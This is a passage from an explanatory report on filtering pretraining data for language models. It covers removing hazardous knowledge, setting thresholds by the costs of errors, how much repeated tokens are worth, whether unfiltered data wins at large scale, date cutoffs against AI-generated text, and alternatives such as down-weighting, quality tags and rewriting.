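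Rathi and Radford tested the objection that a model must understand medicine to know when to refuse medical questions. They trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. If the objection were right, the filtered models should have done badly. One filtered model, trained on data with medical tokens replaced, refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

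Their explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic writing is harder to recognize this way, because most of its words also appear in harmless text. The filtered models did struggle to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A developer might therefore have trouble getting a model to answer questions on one removed subject and refuse them on another.

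Developers can also rewrite harmful material instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) combines a filter, rewritten versions of unsafe web pages that put the material in a safer context, and generated examples of refusals. Rewriting could preserve some of the understanding that Li and colleagues consider useful, but it would still have to remove precise dangerous facts.

### Knowledge that arrives after training

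Even a perfect pretraining filter can't control what text a model is given later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made them worse at using it, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

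Filtering has a serious limitation in that many models can now search the web, where they can find the dangerous material that was removed from their training data. Some critics argue that filtering is therefore redundant, because a developer needs safeguards to stop a model from using dangerous material it finds, and those safeguards should also work on material it has memorized. A capable enough model might also work out some of the missing knowledge for itself.

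The argument is strongest for models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can monitor requests and answers. Even there, filtering could add a second layer of protection. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the knowledge would have to reason more when answering a request, which gives a monitor more to examine if the model writes its reasoning down. A company could also offer the filtered model to the public and give approved scientists a version with the missing material restored.

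For an open-weight model, the argument mostly fails, because whoever downloads it can remove the other safeguards. A user would have to find the missing knowledge before supplying it in a prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find it through a search tool could also read it without the model's help.

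## Setting the threshold: purity against coverage

A stricter threshold raises purity but lowers coverage. The best balance depends on how harmful each kind of error is. It also depends on how much text the training run needs, because a developer who runs out of good pages has to repeat them.

### A rule for a single page

Suppose a page has probability *P* of being unwanted. Write c_FN for the cost of a miss and c_FP for the cost of a wrongful removal. Keeping the page costs P × c_FN on average, and removing it costs (1 − P) × c_FP. Removal is cheaper when

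P > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Only the ratio of the two penalties matters. In the table, the penalty for a wrongful removal is 1, and the penalties for misses are made up but plausible. The last two columns apply these penalties to 1,000 pages that each have a 10% chance of being unwanted.

| Kind of text | Cost of a miss | Remove when P is above | Cost of keeping all 1,000 | Cost of removing all 1,000 |
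|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk | 0.25 | 80% | 25 | 900 |
| Generated | 1 | 50% | 100 | 900 |
| Hazardous | 99 | 1% | 9,900 | 900 |

With these penalties, the curator should keep the pages that might be junk or generated and remove the ones that might be hazardous. No single threshold does both. A threshold of 50% for everything would raise the penalty on the hazardous pages from 900 to 9,900, and a threshold of 1% would raise the penalty on the junk from 25 to 900.

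*P* has to be a real probability, which a classifier's raw score usually isn't. Developers often train detectors on equal numbers of wanted and unwanted documents. If the score is accurate for that even mix, the probability for a page from the pool follows from

P / (1 − P) = [score / (1 − score)] × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)]

A score of 0.9 then means a 75% chance that a page is unwanted if a quarter of the pool is unwanted. If only one page in 1,000 is hazardous, the same score means a 0.9% chance, just under the 1% threshold in the table. A good-set quality classifier doesn't estimate *P*. The curator can estimate it by labeling a few hundred pages in each band of scores and using the share that are unwanted.

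The harm from each filtering error isn't fixed either. If the harm from generated text grows with the square of its share, as *Strong Model Collapse* predicts, each missed document does less harm as the corpus gets cleaner. Planted documents may have no effect until enough of them get through. Wrongly removing a page does more harm when few others could replace it, as with pages in dialects or on subjects that quality classifiers already score low.

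### Running short of good text

The DCLM filter leaves 3.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens, which would take more than five passes, or epochs, over that corpus. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme case in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens, so training on the 15 trillion or more that developers now use for production models would take 24 epochs.

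This changes the cost of removing a page. Let *v* be the value of showing the model a good token once more, compared with a fresh good token, and suppose that junk is worth nothing. A wrongful removal replaces a fresh good token with a repeat, so it costs 1 − v. A miss puts junk where a repeat could have gone, so it costs *v*. The rule becomes

P > 1 − v

A developer with more good text than the training run can use never needs to repeat any, so *v* is effectively 1. The threshold is then close to zero, and the developer should keep only the pages most certain to be good. If another repeat is worth half as much as fresh text, the developer should keep any page that is more likely good than junk. If repeats are worthless, the developer should keep every page.

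The main question is therefore how much repeated data is worth. The usual reference is a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), that study found that training for about four epochs does almost no harm compared with using fresh data, that useful gains continue to roughly 16 epochs, and that gains end at about 40.

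Chai and Xiong (2026) measured this more directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* by comparing each repeated run with models of the same size trained once on fresh text. On average, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. After that, the value depended on the number of training tokens per parameter. With eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 fresh tokens at 300 tokens per parameter, and zero or less at 5. By the rule above, the developer training at 300 tokens per parameter should remove pages with more than a 35% chance of being junk, and the one training at 5 should keep everything. The true threshold for the developer at 300 is higher than 35%, because the last repeat is worth less than the average one.

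The number of epochs at which the average repeat falls to half the value of fresh text was about

2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

or five to six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and ten or eleven at 300. For the extra loss from repetition, they fitted

ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

The loss is in bits per byte, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The table applies the formula to a training run of fixed length as the filter gets stricter.

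| Unique text, as a share of the run | Epochs | Extra loss at 20 tokens per parameter | Extra loss at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 0.061 | 0.003 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 0.290 | 0.016 |

A small model trained for a long time can therefore use a much stricter filter than a large model trained briefly. With a fixed corpus of a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. The formula comes from models of at most 361 million parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for large models.

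Too much repetition can also do harm. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a limit on how much a repeated corpus can be worth, however many epochs the developer adds. But in about a quarter of the cases that Chai and Xiong could compare, the repeated run did worse than a single epoch on the same text. Finishing all the repeats of one part of the corpus before starting the next also raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, so it is better to spread repeats out.

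### Does the best strictness follow a formula?

Mizrahi and colleagues tried to find one. They ranked pages by how closely they resembled questions from the training portions of ten benchmarks, then kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of the pool. They trained 53 models on each selection and estimated which share worked best at each level of training compute *C*, measured in FLOPs (the total number of arithmetic operations). The best percentage to keep was

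4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25 on Nemotron-CC

6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14 on DCLM-RefinedWeb

With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore keep 1.8 times as much of the first pool but only 1.4 times as much of the second. The formulas agree closely for small runs and then separate:

| Training compute | Nemotron-CC | DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 4% | 4% |
| 10²³ FLOPs | 22% | 10% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs | Everything | 33% |

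The last row is roughly the scale of the largest training runs, according to Mohri and colleagues. But the largest model behind these fits used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so that row extrapolates by a factor of more than 80,000 and shouldn't guide anyone's choice. Both pools had already gone through basic filters, so 10% of either is a much smaller share of the raw crawl. When the researchers kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained it for longer, the best share grew more slowly, in proportion to the number of tokens to the power 0.13.

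Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same pattern with ordinary good-set classifiers. They varied the good set, the size of the model and the length of training, and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise in the benchmark scores. They suspect the earlier result depends on extrapolation. Their own models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, which may be too small to show a gradual trend.

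The direction of the trend seems more believable than either exponent, since it appeared in two pools and there is good reason to expect it. Mizrahi and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of text, so none of their models had to repeat any. Scarcity would push the best share up further. Developers can also filter too strictly on any budget. Gao (2021) found in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse on many tasks, probably because the quality score only approximates what developers want.

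### The case for no filter at all

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* goes furthest in this direction. Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset gives the best model when compute is unlimited. They could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they took a random sample of about 670 million tokens and shrank the filtered versions in proportion. Scaling the datasets down together matters because an ordinary small trial never runs out of good text, which makes strict filters look better than they would in a large run.

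They compared the unfiltered sample with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. Three used a single rule each (English, repetition or common words), one used the whole rule-based stage, and one used the full DCLM filter. They trained models from 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, for increasingly long runs, and measured loss on three sets of clean English text.

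With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six datasets. The smallest model did better on most of the five filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. The lowest loss on the unfiltered sample, 3.37, came from the largest model, and loss was still falling as model size increased.

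The strictest version contained only 14 million tokens, so it was bound to lose eventually, but it also lost when the researchers used the same filter with 100 million tokens. The English-only version lost too, even though the test text was English, so the pages in other languages did no lasting harm and may have helped.

The team then deliberately added junk, either strings of invented words made from random letters or extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds made the 15-million-parameter model worse. The random strings did little damage to the 330-million-parameter model, and the shuffled pages improved it after about 11 billion training tokens, even when they outnumbered the real pages. Only the version with eight times as much shuffled text as real text had not caught up by the end of training.

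Shuffled pages still contain some information. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. The researchers think that a large model can learn junk separately from good text, while a small one has to use the same limited capacity for both. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model of rank *r*, where rank measures capacity. If the tasks have inputs that are easy to tell apart, the lowest possible error is

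noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

where each σ² is the importance of one pattern, from largest to smallest. Once *r* is as large as the number of patterns, the extra terms vanish and the junk costs nothing.

To see whether this would hold for the full pool, they varied the sample from 670 million to 10 billion tokens and compared unfiltered text only with the output of the rule-based filter. The larger the sample, the more training a model needed before unfiltered text gave better results. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one epoch with the smallest sample, three with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model never did better on unfiltered text with the largest sample. Extending the trend to all 240 trillion tokens of the DCLM pool, they found that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text near 10³⁰ FLOPs, which they estimate is about 2,000 times the compute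 of the largest current runs. They cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030.

Two calculations gave the figure of 10³⁰, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four epochs, but they imply very different models. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the first assumption gives roughly 17 trillion parameters and 42 epochs, and the second gives 170 trillion parameters. The prediction is also extrapolated from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the full pool. It is decent evidence that the crossing is far away, but much weaker evidence about where it is.

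The study used dense models (which use all their parameters for every token) and did not train them further into assistants. But the main limitation for a curator today is that the pool ends before 2023 and so contains very little AI-generated text.

### False text that looks good

Mohri and colleagues don't extend this tolerance to false text that looks good. A model trained often enough on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it, and extra capacity won't prevent that. They searched the crawl for documents relevant to exam questions in four subjects and used a language model to judge them. Documents that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1.

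The paper includes a formula for when filtering helps with such errors. Let *a* be the share of the relevant text that gives the right answer. Let *k* be the rate at which the filter keeps wrong text divided by the rate at which it keeps right text. For a model that answers in proportion to the relevant text it has seen, filtering lowers the loss on that question by

−log[a + (1 − a)k]

If 92% of the text is right, as a ratio of 12 to 1 implies, even a perfect filter (*k* = 0) gains only 0.08. If fluent errors lowered that share to 60%, a perfect filter would gain 0.51. But a quality classifier that scores style would keep right and wrong pages at about the same rate, so *k* would be about 1 and the gain about zero, however strict the threshold. A very strict filter could even make things worse by removing the few pages that have the right answer.

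So the study's evidence for looser filters applies mainly to junk. It doesn't cover errors stated confidently in generated pages, or dangerous knowledge. For dangerous knowledge, Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as training compute grows.

### Why strict filters still make sense today

On current budgets, quality filters save a lot of compute. In tests by Mizrahi and colleagues, the DCLM filter cut the compute needed to match a model trained on unfiltered data by a factor of 2.6 on one pool and 1.9 on the other. Their own benchmark-based selection cut it by a factor of 4.7 on both. The saving varied widely by task. On Nemotron-CC, it was more than tenfold for school science questions but less than twofold for working out what a pronoun refers to.

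The factor of 4.7 overstates the filter's general benefit, because the filter selected text that resembled the benchmarks used to measure it. On 39 other benchmarks, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on that selection from DCLM-RefinedWeb scored 44.2, the same as one trained on the unfiltered pool. The model trained on the DCLM filter's selection scored 46.3. The DCLM filter's smaller saving is therefore probably a better guide to how strict filtering affects a general-purpose model.

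These comparisons had plenty of text, but strict filtering can still produce better models when it forces repetition. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained for ten epochs on DCLM's selection with models trained for one epoch on the pool it came from, which was ten times larger. The models trained on the strict selection did better at every budget tested, up to 12.6 billion parameters and 252 billion tokens.

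Weight decay pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training, which discourages memorization. With the usual setting, a model trained for ten epochs on filtered text scored 0.489 on the benchmark, compared with 0.550 for one epoch on the same amount of fresh text from the same filter. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-epoch score to 0.523.

The two studies don't really conflict. Fang and colleagues fixed the number of training tokens and asked which corpus produced the better model. Mohri and colleagues kept training until neither corpus could improve the model much further. Fang and colleagues expect the more loosely filtered corpus, repeated a few times, to produce the better model once data is much scarcer than compute.

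For now, a reasonable approach is to filter as strictly as possible without exceeding four or five epochs for a model trained near 20 tokens per parameter, or about ten for a smaller model trained much longer. A run of 15 trillion tokens could then use the 3.8 trillion that DCLM's filter leaves, but the 630 billion in the top tenth of Nemotron-CC would be too few. The curator should test thresholds on a scaled-down pool, as Mohri and colleagues did, so that the small models repeat their text as often as the large one will.

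### Cutting off the corpus at a date

Using only crawls from before 2022 would exclude nearly all generated text, more reliably than any detector could. But the pretraining data would contain nothing about later events, products, laws or research. The corpus also could never grow, so each larger training run would have to repeat the old text more often or include more low-quality text.

By the cost rule, if 24% of a recent crawl is generated, discarding the whole crawl makes sense only if a miss does more than three times as much harm as a wrongful removal. Many of the human pages also exist in older crawls, so only the new ones would be lost. Pew's detector flagged about 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, and at that share the required ratio would fall to about two. A curator can also filter the crawl instead of discarding it. If 24% of the pages are generated, a detector with 90%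 sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would reduce that share to about 3% of the pages that remain. Discarding those remaining pages as well would make sense only if a miss did about 31 times as much harm as a wrongful removal.

Dates are more useful for setting different thresholds for older and newer pages. A page saved before 2022 was almost certainly written by a human, so running a detector on it can only cause wrongful removals. The open Pangram model would wrongly remove about 4.5% of English-only pages. The curator can skip the detector for pages from before 2022 and use a fairly loose quality filter, since the evidence that large models tolerate junk comes from text of about that age. Newer pages need the detector and probably a stricter quality threshold. The curator should use the crawl date rather than the date on the page.

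There seems to be no published comparison of a model trained this way with one trained on data filtered the same way for every year. A developer who needs only a little recent knowledge could also add a small set of new pages from trusted publishers to an old corpus, or let the model search the web when people use it.

### Alternatives to removal

A threshold gives full weight to a page just above it and none to a page just below. Down-weighting avoids this jump by showing the model better pages more often. Fang and colleagues tested this by setting the number of copies of each document according to its quality rank. When they had far more text than they needed, using the best documents once each worked as well as including up to four copies of the very best (46.1 and 46.0 on 22 tasks, against 44.4 for random selection). When the source had only about twice as many tokens as the training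 run used, varying the number of copies by rank did best.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, a study from ByteDance, worked out how far to take this. They sorted 3.7 trillion tokens into six quality bands and assumed that what a model learns from a band rises with the number of repeats *R* in proportion to

1 − e^(−λR / log K)

where *K* is the number of training tokens and λ depends on the model. In one comparison, a model that saw the top 5% of text about 16 times ended up worse than one that saw it about 10 times and had more variety in the rest. After fitting the formula to small models, the researchers could predict the loss of runs with up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%.

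They then used the formula to find the best mixture for a model with 2.5 billion parameters. Half of it came from the top 5% of text, 49% from the next 15%, and 1% from the next 20%. The mixture left out the bottom 60% entirely, even though the method could have included small amounts of it. At that scale, down-weighting amounts to a strict filter that repeats some of the remaining text more than the rest.

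A developer can keep every page and tag each one with a short note on its source or quality. The model can then learn from a poor page without learning to write like one, and the developer asks for high quality when using the model. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) compares three uses of the same quality scores in training robots: weighting the training examples, removing the worst half, and adding a quality tag to each instruction. The researchers leave out some of the tags during training, which should help the model work without them. However, robot demonstrations are a poor guide to web pages, and any errors the classifier makes carry over into the tags.

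The evidence for rewriting is better. Niklaus and colleagues took the FineWeb pages with the lowest educational scores and had a small model turn them into tutorials. They evaluated the results on the same benchmarks as in their other tests.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Low-scoring pages only | 8.83 |
| Half low-scoring pages, half tutorials made from them | 9.63 |
| High-scoring pages only | 11.82 |
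| Half high-scoring pages, half tutorials made from low-scoring ones | 12.99 |
| Half high-scoring pages, half tutorials made from high-scoring ones | 14.30 |

Weak pages became useful after rewriting, but only alongside good original text, and rewriting good pages helped more. This suggests a developer should rewrite the best pages first, then move down the ranking as those run out. Producing the team's 486-billion-token dataset took about 14,700 GPU-hours, a modest cost of roughly $60,000 at $4 an hour.

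The rewriting model can make its output too uniform. In a sample of 10,000 of Qwen 3's math problems, 7,619 started with the same word. SmolLM2 followed the instructions less reliably, and only 68% of a smaller sample had complete solutions, but training on its varied output produced better models. Rewriting can also preserve false claims, and it preserved most of the planted ones described earlier.

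These methods work best for pages of doubtful quality. They are poor substitutes for removing hazardous text, because a model can still learn a dangerous fact from a page that is rarely sampled, tagged with a warning, or rewritten by another model.
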